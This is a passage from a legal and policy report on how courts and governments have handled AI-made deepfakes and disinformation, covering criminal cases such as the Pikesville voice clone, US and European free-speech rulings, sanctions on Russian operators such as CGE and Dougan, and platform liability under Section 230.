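*‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports a statement in which prosecutors described how Darien did it. He bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert. Someone then edited the clip and added background noise to make it more realistic. Darien emailed it to two teachers, and about half an hour later it reached social media, where an Instagram account with 261,000 followers shared it.

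The school district removed Eiswert from the school at once. Angry callers overwhelmed the front desk, staff reported feeling unsafe, and police patrolled Eiswert's home after he received threats.

Eiswert told detectives on the first day that the recording was an AI fake and that he suspected Darien, but proving it took much longer. A forensic expert found traces of AI generation. Police needed nine months to get into Darien's phone, where they found a search for "AI Voice Cloning". In Darien's email account, they also found an audio file whose name described the principal as racist.

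In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. He did so to a single misdemeanour, disturbing school operations, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. The original charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. The maximum for disturbing a school is six months, so the sentence was severe for the offence, though light for the damage to Eiswert. (Darien later pleaded guilty in a separate federal case over the sexual exploitation of children, according to The Baltimore Banner. It carries at least 15 years in prison and does not concern the recording.)

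Darien could have committed the same crime without AI, by hiring an actor to imitate Eiswert or by wilfully disrupting the school with a true story. The county's chief prosecutor, Scott Shellenberger, supported a bill to ban AI impersonation, but it failed in the 2025 legislative session, according to Newsday. Darien's lawyer argued that Darien could not have foreseen criminal charges over such a new kind of act. That is a fair complaint about using a school-discipline law against a forgery, but anyone who sends teachers a fake recording of their principal should expect an uproar.

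An older case shows the risk of basing a prosecution on the use of AI. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a mother of making deepfake videos of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. Prosecutors later dropped that allegation because they could not prove it. A jury still convicted her of harassment in 2022 for the messages she had sent, a charge that did not depend on whether the videos were real.

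### Verdicts in other countries

Elsewhere, the clearest conviction is that of Ye Lin in Singapore. Ye Lin used AI, but the false-message offence would also have covered a typed lie or a doctored photograph.

Courts in England have applied the false communications offence in cases that did not involve AI. During the riots of August 2024, a man in Derby pretended on a TikTok livestream to be running from a far-right mob. He said it was a joke, but he pleaded guilty and received three months in prison. The case suggests how a court might treat an AI clip of a mob posted during a riot, when an intention to frighten people is easy to infer, but it is a weaker guide to how a court would treat a fake flood posted at a calmer time.

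The best-known German ruling came in a civil case. In February 2024, at the federal government's request, a Berlin court banned an art group's deepfake in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appeared to announce proceedings to outlaw the far-right party AfD.

Italy's AI-specific offence took effect in October 2025 and cannot apply to earlier conduct, and Italian trials are slow. The AI wording in France's montage offence is also recent. Most reports of AI-made political falsehoods in India, South Korea and Taiwan cover only an arrest, a police inquiry or a takedown. Some of these cases may have ended in convictions that went unreported, since newspapers are more likely to cover an arrest during an election campaign than a small fine a year later. Published Chinese judgments are also scarce.

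### What separates convictions from acquittals

The presence of an identifiable victim does not fully explain the verdicts, though it helps prosecutors because a jury can see who suffered. Eiswert lost his post and received threats. Sullivan and the 11 voters on Kramer's charge sheet were also identifiable victims, while Ye Lin's picture of a crocodile harmed nobody's reputation.

Concrete disruption seems to matter more. In Pikesville and at Pandan Reservoir, witnesses could describe what the falsehood had interrupted. The New Hampshire prosecutors had indignant recipients, but the felony concerned an attempt, and the primary went ahead and Biden won. The law did not require prosecutors to prove an effect, but jurors may have wanted one before convicting someone of a crime with a seven-year maximum sentence.

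The fit between statute and conduct best explains the outcomes. The state's charges against Kramer depended on the status of an election and on who counts as a candidate, whereas Darien's offence, Ye Lin's offence and the caller-ID law that the FCC used against Kramer depended on neither. Free-speech protection also pushes American prosecutors towards narrow statutes like those the state used.

A Michigan case supports this explanation. In 2020 two political operatives, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, sent a robocall warning mainly Black voters that authorities and debt collectors would use postal-voting records to track them. The state supreme court limited the offence to deliberate lies about voting requirements or procedures, and the two men then entered pleas, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Plead to Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). Their recording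 gave their names and made specific false claims about what would happen to people who voted by post. Kramer's script only implied its false claim, so his lawyer could call it commentary.

The convictions may instead reflect defendants' decisions not to contest the charges. Darien, Ye Lin, the man in Derby and the two Michigan operatives all gave up their right to a full trial. Of the two defendants who contested everything, Kramer was acquitted and Mackey had his conviction overturned on appeal. A plea shows that a defendant preferred a known sentence to the risk of a worse one, not that a jury would have convicted. After Kramer's acquittal, defence lawyers in similar election cases have less reason to advise a plea.

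## Constitutional rulings on laws against false speech

Judges' rulings on whether a state may punish lies explain why a post can be a crime in one country and protected in another. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, an American who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. In South Korea, a video like this could be a crime in the 90 days before an election if it was realistic enough, even with the label. In California, a federal judge struck down a law that would have let people sue Kohls over it.

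### Falsity alone is not enough

The American rule on false speech comes from *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act by six votes to three. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, had made that claim at a public meeting in 2007, though he had never served in the military.

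The six justices disagreed about the reasons. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Governments may punish lies in established categories such as fraud, defamation and perjury, in which the lie causes some further harm. Kennedy added that the government could publish a list of medal winners for anyone to check. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, applied a more lenient test and thought that a narrower law might survive. The one Congress passed in 2013 covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

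Breyer's opinion is more relevant to false reports of disasters. He accepted laws against lies about crimes and catastrophes, but observed that such laws usually require foreseeable public harm or a falsehood very likely to cause it. An American prosecutor could therefore charge the maker of a fake flood video if it was likely to prompt a rescue response, but not just because it was fake and popular.

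### Kohls v. Bonta

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had publicly denounced Kohls's video, signed two bills on election deepfakes. AB 2839 let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" deepfake sue whoever made or reposted it. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such posts. Kohls sued the same day.

Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839, California's law on political deepfakes, in October 2024. Law scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that the case was the first test of official efforts to police political deepfakes, and that Mendez seemed "very skeptical" of restricting even knowing falsehoods in campaigns. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

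Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law, because AB 2839 singled out speech about elections and penalised deepfakes that could hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. This test requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the fake Biden calls among the evidence. The state lost because it had not shown that narrower measures would fail.

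Mendez suggested several less restrictive alternatives to AB 2839. California could punish only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting, or only checkable claims about when, where and how to vote, and it could let only the injured candidate sue. Candidates could already use defamation and privacy law, and the state could pay for voter education. California compared its law to fraud, but Mendez replied that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, whereas AB 2839 required only a reasonable likelihood of harm.

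The state's position on satire was inconsistent. In 2024 its lawyers argued that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. In 2025 they argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies because they were not presented as authentic. When Mendez asked whether the law covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position. Mendez treated that as a sign that the law was unconstitutionally vague, because satirists could hardly know what it covered if the state did not.

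AB 2839 exempted satire that carried a disclaimer, but Mendez found that the required text would often fill the whole screen and "would kill the joke". He held that the state may not force satirists to add it. This reasoning puts other American labelling duties for political satire at risk, though courts might uphold a small label. The EU's AI Act avoids part of the problem by letting makers of evidently satirical deepfakes disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil the work.

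The ruling is weakest where it relies on corrections to counter deepfakes. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, and X's chatbot Grok already worked at scale. But in August 2024 five states' chief election officials had complained that Grok was giving voters false information about ballot deadlines. Mendez did not have to find the plaintiffs' expert more convincing, because the state had the burden of proof.

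Mendez barred California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839, but only against the three plaintiffs. A private party could still sue another satirist under the law, but would have to persuade a judge that Mendez was wrong.

AB 2655 gave platforms 72 hours to remove a reported deepfake, according to Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. It failed for a different reason. Mendez ruled that it was overridden by Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The final judgment from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) bars the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble, and leaves some of their other claims undecided. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and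 March 2026. The platforms also rely on the First Amendment in the appeal, so they could still win if the judges reject the Section 230 argument.

### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Challenges in three other states have produced different results:

| Law | Position in the courts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2023 | In force | The challengers waited too long or could not show that the law threatened them |
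| Hawaii, Act 191 | Struck down in January 2026 | Less restrictive measures were available |
| Montana, 2025 | Blocked for one political committee in September 2026 | Probably violates the First Amendment |

Minnesota's law is the most important for criminal liability because it makes sharing some election deepfakes a crime. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in September 2024. A trial judge refused to suspend it and found that Kohls, who labels his videos as parody, faced no real risk of prosecution. She also excluded testimony from the state's misinformation expert because a chatbot had invented some of the sources he cited.

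In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal to block Minnesota's political deepfake ban during Franson's lawsuit, because she had waited 16 months after the law was passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court agreed that she had standing, a sufficient personal stake to sue (Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026)), so she can keep challenging the law while it stays in force.

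X sued separately in 2025, and the judge put its constitutional claims on hold while the other case was on appeal (Internet Cases, 2025, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*). In December 2025 she ruled against X's Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). X amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the amended version too, arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

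None of these rulings settles whether Minnesota's deepfake law violates the First Amendment. The law may be hard to defend because in 2014 the Eighth Circuit struck down an older Minnesota law that made it a crime to lie about a ballot question. The state can argue that a cloned voice deceives people more effectively than a written claim, and that the deepfake law is narrower because it covers only depictions of real people who did not consent.

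Hawaii's law covered people who recklessly distributed deceptive election advertisements (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026)). Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down, finding that the state had not shown that educating voters would be less effective than the law. She also objected that enforcement would depend on an agency's own "value judgments and biases", according to The Washington Times (2026).

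The Montana case shows how such laws can reach beyond deception. It involved political mailers with AI-made pictures. One set showed candidates holding pride flags, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Few voters could have mistaken the petrol pump picture for a photograph, but the candidates and their allies complained to the state's election regulator. The law carries criminal as well as civil penalties.

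In August 2026, just before a court hearing, the regulator decided that the mailers were satire and promised to dismiss the complaints. Judge Susan Watters still blocked enforcement against the committee and its organiser, because the earlier complaints and the regulator's response gave them good reason to fear further complaints (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

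### What a conspiracy charge must prove

American courts are most willing to let governments punish lies about how to vote, such as Douglass Mackey's fake 2016 advertisements for voting by text. The number in the advertisements received texts from about 4,900 phone numbers. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt states' power to ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures, so the trial court refused to dismiss Mackey's case on free-speech grounds.

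In July 2025 an appeals court ordered Mackey's acquittal without deciding whether the First Amendment protected his posts. He had been convicted of conspiracy against rights, which requires an agreement between at least two people. The prosecutors' main evidence was that he belonged to private Twitter groups where other members made and discussed similar images. The court found no adequate proof that he had seen those discussions, let alone joined the plan. Posting the same kind of image as other people, even for the same purpose, is not an agreement with them.

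AI makes this gap in federal law more important, because a conspiracy requires an agreement between people and a chatbot cannot be a co-conspirator. In 2016, someone making a fake advertisement might have needed a designer, or at least a friend's picture. One person can now generate the picture, voice and text alone. To charge someone who acted alone, prosecutors would need a state law like New Hampshire's, which does not require an agreement.

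### Europe's proportionality test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but lets states restrict it. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a law clearly provided for the restriction, whether it pursued a legitimate aim such as preventing disorder or protecting others' rights, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". Necessity requires a pressing social need and a proportionate penalty. The court gives national authorities some latitude. If it finds that a state violated someone's rights, the state must remedy the violation, but the court does not strike down the law itself.

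The closest precedent to an election deepfake is *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005). During the 1999 presidential campaign, Sergey Salov, a lawyer working for an opposition candidate, handed out copies of a forged edition of the parliamentary newspaper announcing that President Leonid Kuchma had died. A court convicted him of interfering with voters' rights by fraud and gave him a suspended five-year sentence. He lost his licence to practise law.

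The European Court found a violation of Article 10, holding that it does not forbid people to pass on information they strongly suspect is false. The judges stressed that Salov had not made the forgery, that it was not proved he knew it was false, and that he had distributed only eight copies. The decision is much more helpful to someone who reshares a deepfake than to the person who generates it. A user who knowingly faked a candidate's death and reached a million people would differ from Salov on all three points.

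Fast court procedures raise a separate problem. *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) concerned a local candidate whose campaign booklet criticised municipal officials. Polish election law gave judges 24 hours to rule on allegedly false campaign material, and they ordered him to stop distributing the booklet, correct it and apologise. The European Court accepted that states need quick remedies against false election news, but found a violation because the Polish judges had called his criticism lies without properly examining whether it had some factual basis.

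Since 2018, French judges have been able to order the removal of false election claims within 48 hours during the three months before a national vote. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that judges order removal only when a claim is obviously false and obviously threatens the vote. In 2019, two opposition politicians used the law to seek the removal of a tweet in which the interior minister said May Day protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The judge refused because the tweet exaggerated real events. Under this test, a judge would probably order the removal of a cloned voice announcing a false election date, but not of a misleading description of a real protest.

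### Official fact-checkers in India and Singapore

India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, such as public order and defamation, and falsity is not among them. In 2023 the central government nevertheless gave itself the power to set up a fact-check unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" online claims about its own business. A platform that left such a post up could lose its protection from liability. The comedian Kunal Kamra, who often mocks the government, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court with several media organisations.

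India's 2023 rule against false online claims about the central government relied on a government fact-checking unit to identify them. Two Bombay High Court judges split in January 2024 on Kunal Kamra's challenge to the rule. The government appointed the unit that March, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. In September 2024 a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie in Kamra's favour. He found that the rule was vague, that it went beyond the constitutional grounds for restricting speech, and that nothing justified restricting a claim online that a newspaper could print. The Supreme Court can still overrule the decision.

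The Bombay ruling did not affect India's criminal offences, which depend on public alarm or disorder and so are easier to defend under the constitution. Even a successful challenge to an offence may not stop arrests. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which covered offensive messages and some false ones. Six years later, campaigners showed the court that hundreds of cases under the section were still open.

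Singapore's Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about a similar power in October 2021, when it upheld the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act. The news site The Online Citizen and the opposition Singapore Democratic Party had challenged ministers' correction orders under the law. Much of the difference from India comes from Singapore's constitution, which lets parliament impose restrictions it considers "necessary or expedient" for purposes such as public order and so leaves judges little room to substitute their own view.

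The court held that judges must decide for themselves what a post means to a reasonable reader, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is false. But the speaker has to start the challenge and raise a reasonable suspicion that the order was wrong, and the correction stays up in the meantime. The Singapore Democratic Party won only a small part of its appeal. The Court of Appeal is Singapore's highest court, so the ruling stands unless the court later overrules it. The ruling concerned correction orders, so a prosecutor who brings a criminal charge under the act must still prove the falsehood beyond reasonable doubt.

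### China's limits outside the constitution

China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but no court can strike down a law for violating it. That power belongs to the national legislature and its Standing Committee, which itself adopted the offence of spreading false disaster information in 2015. A defendant can argue only that the law does not cover their conduct.

Judicial interpretations, which are binding guidance from the top court, can support that argument. In 2013 the court set a threshold for online defamation of 5,000 views or 500 reposts. The same year, it explained what counts as seriously disrupting social order for the related offence of spreading false terrorist information, with examples including evacuations, disrupted flights and trains, and suspended classes. These look more serious than the phone calls to the park in Ma's case. Judges need not apply that list to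 AI-made disaster rumours, but defence lawyers could reasonably ask them to.

China's top court has also criticised the police informally. In January 2020 its social media account published an article about the people whom Wuhan police had punished for "rumours" of SARS. It argued that authorities should tolerate information that is not entirely false, and that the public might have been better off believing the rumour and wearing masks. The article had no legal force, and police had already reprimanded Li Wenliang when it appeared.

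Otherwise, the main limit is the discretion of the police and their superiors. In 2017 police in Hebei province detained a man for complaining online that a hospital canteen's food was poor and expensive. They withdrew the penalty after a public outcry. A detainee can also ask for a review or sue, but a five-day detention is usually over before a judge hears the case.

### Who decides, and how quickly

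The best argument against punishing falsehood is that officials are often a party to the dispute. The Indian unit would have ruled only on claims about the central government, and Wuhan's police were suppressing news that embarrassed the city. Even honest officials can cause harm by being wrong early in an epidemic, when the public most needs dissenting reports. Defenders can answer that courts already decide what is true in every fraud and perjury trial, but in those trials a judge or jury hears both sides before anyone is punished. Chinese administrative detention does not offer such a hearing.

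The best argument for these laws is that corrections come after the damage is done. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The country's pre-election silence, during which the media may not report on the campaign, made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost, though nobody has shown that it changed the result. Voters cannot vote again if they hear a correction after the election, and correcting a false flood report does not help people already injured in a stampede.

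Criminal prosecution is slower still. New Hampshire charged Kramer four months after the primary, and Ye Lin was sentenced more than three months after his crocodile picture closed the reservoir. As with the fast arrests in India, the need for speed is a better argument for removing and correcting posts quickly than for prison. Punishment can help only by deterring others, and only if they expect the police to find them.

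That justifies a narrow offence, limited to false statements about checkable facts, such as a polling date or whether a bridge has collapsed, that the speaker knew were false and that were likely to cause serious harm. Most of the judges in these cases did not rule out such a law. It would not cover Kohls's parody or the Montana mailers, and it would give little protection against a foreign operation whose staff will never enter the country.

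## Sanctions lists against foreign operators

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury announced that it had added a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), and its director, Valery Korovin, to its sanctions list. According to the announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, CGE used generative AI to produce false stories about the candidates during the 2024 American presidential campaign, and kept the software on its own server in a rented flat. American prosecutors could have indicted CGE's staff instead, but federal courts do not try defendants who never appear.

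The nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin founded CGE, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, allegedly directed and funded the work. The money paid for the server, the rent and at least 100 websites made to look like news outlets. The sites repeated each other's stories, so a reader who checked a claim on a second site would find it confirmed. CGE ran its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it. The Treasury also accused CGE of manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. It did not name the AI model.

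The same announcement covered the Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Treasury alleged that the organisation had planned since 2023 to stir up tension among American voters, but did not mention AI. The legal ground for the sanctions was its tie to the Guards. CGE's tie to the GRU was likewise enough for the Treasury to block its assets, whether or not its stories were false.

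### Whether the American sanctions still apply

The American measures appear to be fully in force. The election sanctions depend on a national emergency declared in 2018, which the president must renew every year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026) extended it for a year from September 2026.

CGE would stay blocked even if that emergency lapsed. AI Analytics' *INTERNATIONAL NON-PROFIT FOUNDATION CENTER FOR GEOPOLITICAL EXPERTISE SDN*, a copy of the American list entry, lists it under four separate programmes, including one on cyberattacks and two on Russia. The Iranian organisation is also listed under counter-terrorism rules, according to the notice in the Federal Register. In July 2026 the Treasury removed 84 entries that *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* describes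 as no longer priorities, including dead people, defunct organisations and targets from more than 20 years ago, and CGE fits none of those descriptions.

The United States now seems less likely to add foreign operators to its sanctions lists. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, so fewer officials collect the evidence for new listings.

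### Dougan and the European lists

The EU created a sanctions regime for Russian "destabilising activities" in October 2024 and added the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) to it on 15 July 2025, according to *Zentrum für Geopolitische Expertise*, an entry in Lursoft's Latvian database. In its reasons for the listing, which OpenSanctions reproduces, the EU mentions AI tools, deepfake videos and hundreds of fake news sites.

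On 15 December 2025 the EU listed John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff with American and Russian citizenship who fled to Russia in 2016. The Moscow Times (2025) adds that he is a former US Marine. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) links him to CopyCop, a network of websites that imitate real media and publish invented stories and AI deepfakes, and to Storm-1516, which spreads videos making false accusations against Western politicians. It also links him to CGE and the GRU. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government.

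The Treasury did not name Dougan when it sanctioned CGE. As an American citizen, he would have much stronger constitutional arguments against an asset freeze than Korovin, and the United States cannot refuse him entry.

Britain listed CGE and Dugin the same month. Firmas.lv's *CENTER FOR GEOPOLITICAL EXPERTISE* gives the legal ground as involvement in "destabilising Ukraine", with no reference to falsehood or AI. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (updated in May 2026) reports that Britain also listed Rybar, a media company that allegedly uses AI-driven content to react quickly to world events, and added 56 more names in May. Of those, 49 worked for the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that clones the websites of real newspapers.

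The EU added more people in June 2026, including an influencer and a bishop (Euronews, 2026, *An influencer and a bishop among EU-sanctioned pro-Russian actors*). On 16 November it listed the agency itself, 24 of its staff and six commentators under the same sanctions regime as Dougan (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). The staff included caricaturists and a system administrator, and Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24. One of the commentators, Chay Bowes, an Irish correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT, is accused of amplifying Storm-1516.

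These governments have listed people who make, fund or spread the material, but no developer of an AI model. The listed party closest to being a technology supplier is AEZA, a hosting company that Britain listed in November 2025 for serving the Social Design Agency's campaigns.

### How a listing works

An EU listing begins with a proposal from the EU's foreign policy chief. The member states' governments must approve it unanimously in the Council, which then publishes the name with a short statement of reasons. The target gets no hearing beforehand, because a warning would give them time to move their money. Besides freezing the target's assets, a listing bars EU citizens and companies from providing them with money or economic resources, according to Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation*. Member states must also refuse listed people entry, except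 their own nationals.

American sanctions prohibit services as well as payments. They also cover any company at least half owned by blocked persons. Foreign banks that deal with a blocked person risk sanctions themselves.

| Place | Who decides | What the government needs | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Treasury | Reason to believe that the person meets the criteria | A petition to the Treasury, or a federal court, which defers heavily to the government |
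| European Union | The member states, unanimously | At least one stated reason with a solid factual basis | The EU's General Court, within about two months |
| United Kingdom | A minister | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement | A request to the minister, then the High Court |

The EU decision on Dougan describes him as "publicly accused" of running CopyCop and cites reports "suggesting" that he receives Russian support. A prosecutor would need documents or witnesses to prove either point. The British paper states that it draws partly on open sources and that other information could contradict its conclusions.

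A listing can still lead to criminal cases in the country that imposed it. Wilfully violating American sanctions carries up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury alleged that the GRU had paid "U.S.-based facilitators" to help CGE, but did not name them. Anyone who knowingly took CGE's money now would commit a crime even if the websites published nothing false.

### Review by the EU courts

EU judges examine the evidence for a listing, and the Council must support its reasons with evidence. The listing stands if at least one reason is proven and is sufficient on its own, even if the others fail. The assets normally stay frozen while the case is pending.

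Many challenges fail before judges consider the evidence. For example, Xavier Moreau, a French businessman whom the EU listed in the same decision as Dougan, sued too late (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*).

People who win in court may still remain under sanctions. In May 2026 the EU court annulled the February 2025 listing of Mikhail Gutseriev, a businessman on the EU's separate Belarus list. According to *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev’s February 2025 Belarus listing* (Lester, 2026), the Council had no current evidence of his business in Belarus and could not prove that he had met President Lukashenko in 2023. It had also cited a Russian music competition that Gutseriev ran and Lukashenko's daughter-in-law won. But the Council had listed him again in February 2026 on the same basis, so he remains under sanctions. A former Russian senator,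 Oleg Tkach, also stayed on a list after the court annulled two decisions to keep him there, according to Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026).

Neither man's case concerned disinformation, but the same court would hear Dougan's case. Each renewal of a listing is a separate decision, so a target may have to sue repeatedly, and the Council can meanwhile fix problems in its file.

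In the United States, by contrast, the burden is on the listed person. According to the US Treasury, they must show that the basis for the listing was insufficient or that circumstances have changed. Since June 2026, people have been able to apply for removal through an online portal, where they can also request some of the information behind the decision.

### Punishment without a conviction

Critics object that governments use these lists to punish speech that no court has found criminal. The objection is strongest for some of the other people listed in the Dougan decision. The Council listed Jacques Baud, a former Swiss army colonel, because he is a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and spreads conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Ukraine orchestrated its own invasion in order to join NATO. Moreau's entry rests on the same claim. The Council did not allege that either man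 used AI, hid his identity or took Russian money. In another round, described on the EU diplomatic service's (EEAS) page *Russian hybrid threats*, the Council listed television presenters for spreading disinformation about the war and "praising Putin's regime".

The consequences also depend on where a person lives. Dougan lives in Moscow and can probably manage without a European bank account. Baud was living in Brussels when the EU listed him, so he needed official permission to use his money for rent and food. A European publisher could not pay him for a book.

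Governments defend sanctions as preventive and reversible measures that impose no criminal record. The US Treasury says the goal is to change behaviour, "not to punish". A listed person remains free to publish, and EU courts have accepted some restriction of speech. In 2017 the General Court upheld the listing of Dmitry Kiselev, who headed a Russian state news agency, and rejected his free-speech argument.

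That reply works well for Dougan and CGE. They are accused of disguising a foreign intelligence service's material as local news, which deceives readers about the source whatever the content. The reply works less well for Baud, who spoke under his own name and, unlike Kiselev, did not run a state agency. Governments could limit listings to people who conceal where material comes from or who work for the foreign state. That would still cover nearly all the AI cases, including Dougan, CGE and the Social Design Agency.

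### Money, websites and models

An asset freeze works best against operators who need Western banks, property or contractors. The GRU allegedly funded CGE, and a travel ban has little effect on staff who never intended to leave Russia. Dougan already faced unrelated criminal charges in Florida.

The websites are harder to stop, because American companies may not sell hosting or domain names to CGE but can easily miss a customer who registers under a false name. American sanctions law also exempts the exchange of information, so Americans may read and repost CGE's articles. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 domains linked to Doppelgänger, but new domains cost a few dollars each.

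The EU has a more direct tool in its sanctions, which it uses mainly against Russian state media. Since 2022 it has banned the distribution of RT's content. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2026 that the ban also applies to free websites, whether or not they make a profit and however much RT content they show, according to the Cyprus News Agency (2026). The legal scholars Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer (2026), in *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen*, credit the EU's sanctions with making RT much less relevant in Europe. But the ban covers only named outlets, and people can generate a new "local newspaper" in an afternoon, faster than the EU can list it.

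Sanctions have even less effect on the AI models. An American company would have to refuse CGE an account, but CGE does not need one. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 models on its own machines. Llama 3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, and nobody can recall copies already on a server in Russia. Martin notes that the EU regime allows bans on transactions involving servers and network equipment. Such a ban might make it harder for the operators to expand, but they could keep using the machines they already own.

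### Whether output fell

British sanctions show the clearest effect. In December 2025 the UK government listed Euromore and Golos, two supposedly independent news sites that allegedly received money from a Russian state-linked foundation. It reports that both then stopped regular operations. By May 2026 it had listed two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, which it described as replacements. The sanctions therefore seem to have forced the operators to start again under new names and lose some money and readers. The UK government is the only source for this account, and it published no figures for articles or visitors before and after the sanctions.

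Sanctions on CGE, however, did not stop the CopyCop network, though it might have grown even faster without them. Recorded Future counted at least 200 new CopyCop websites between March and September 2025. The United States had listed CGE before March, and the EU listed it during that period. The count predates Dougan's own listing, so it is not evidence of whether listing him made a difference. The British paper of May 2026, published five months after he was listed, still described Storm-1516 as repeatedly targeting European politicians.

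## Proceedings against platforms

The operators of Storm-1516 are out of reach in Russia, but governments could pursue the services where their videos spread, such as X, which has staff and revenue in Europe. Regulators fine platforms mostly for neglecting general duties, and criminal cases against a platform over particular falsehoods are very rare. Police in two Indian states opened the clearest examples in 2026, and neither case is publicly known to have reached trial.

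### Section 230 in the United States

Under Section 230, a claim against a platform fails in an American court if the platform runs or uses an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the disputed material, and someone else supplied that material. This applies even if the platform knew the material was false.

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL), then a large internet service, advertised T-shirts joking about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who lived in Seattle, had nothing to do with the shirts, but he was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He told AOL that the advertisements were fake, but more appeared, and he sued. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1997, reasoning that if every complaint could make a platform liable, platforms would delete whatever anyone complained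 about.

The rule also covers people who use a service, so it protects most resharers from civil claims. California's supreme court confirmed this in 2006 in a case about a woman who reposted someone else's article. A resharer who adds a false caption is still responsible for the caption.

Section 230 overrides state criminal laws that conflict with it, but it does not block federal criminal law. In 2016 a California judge dismissed state pimping charges against the people who ran Backpage, a classified advertising site. Federal prosecutors indicted them in 2018.

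The federal exception matters little for misinformation, because Congress has not made false news a crime in general and a platform that merely hosts a post usually lacks the intent that federal offences require. In 2023 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Twitter, Google and Facebook had not aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul by hosting and recommending the group's videos. The suit was civil, but the court drew on criminal law, and a prosecutor would find its reasoning hard to overcome.

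Congress has created a removal duty only for intimate images. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove them, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. A politician whose cloned voice announces a false polling date has no such right to removal. California tried to create one with AB 2655, which failed because of Section 230.

### The Digital Services Act in the EU

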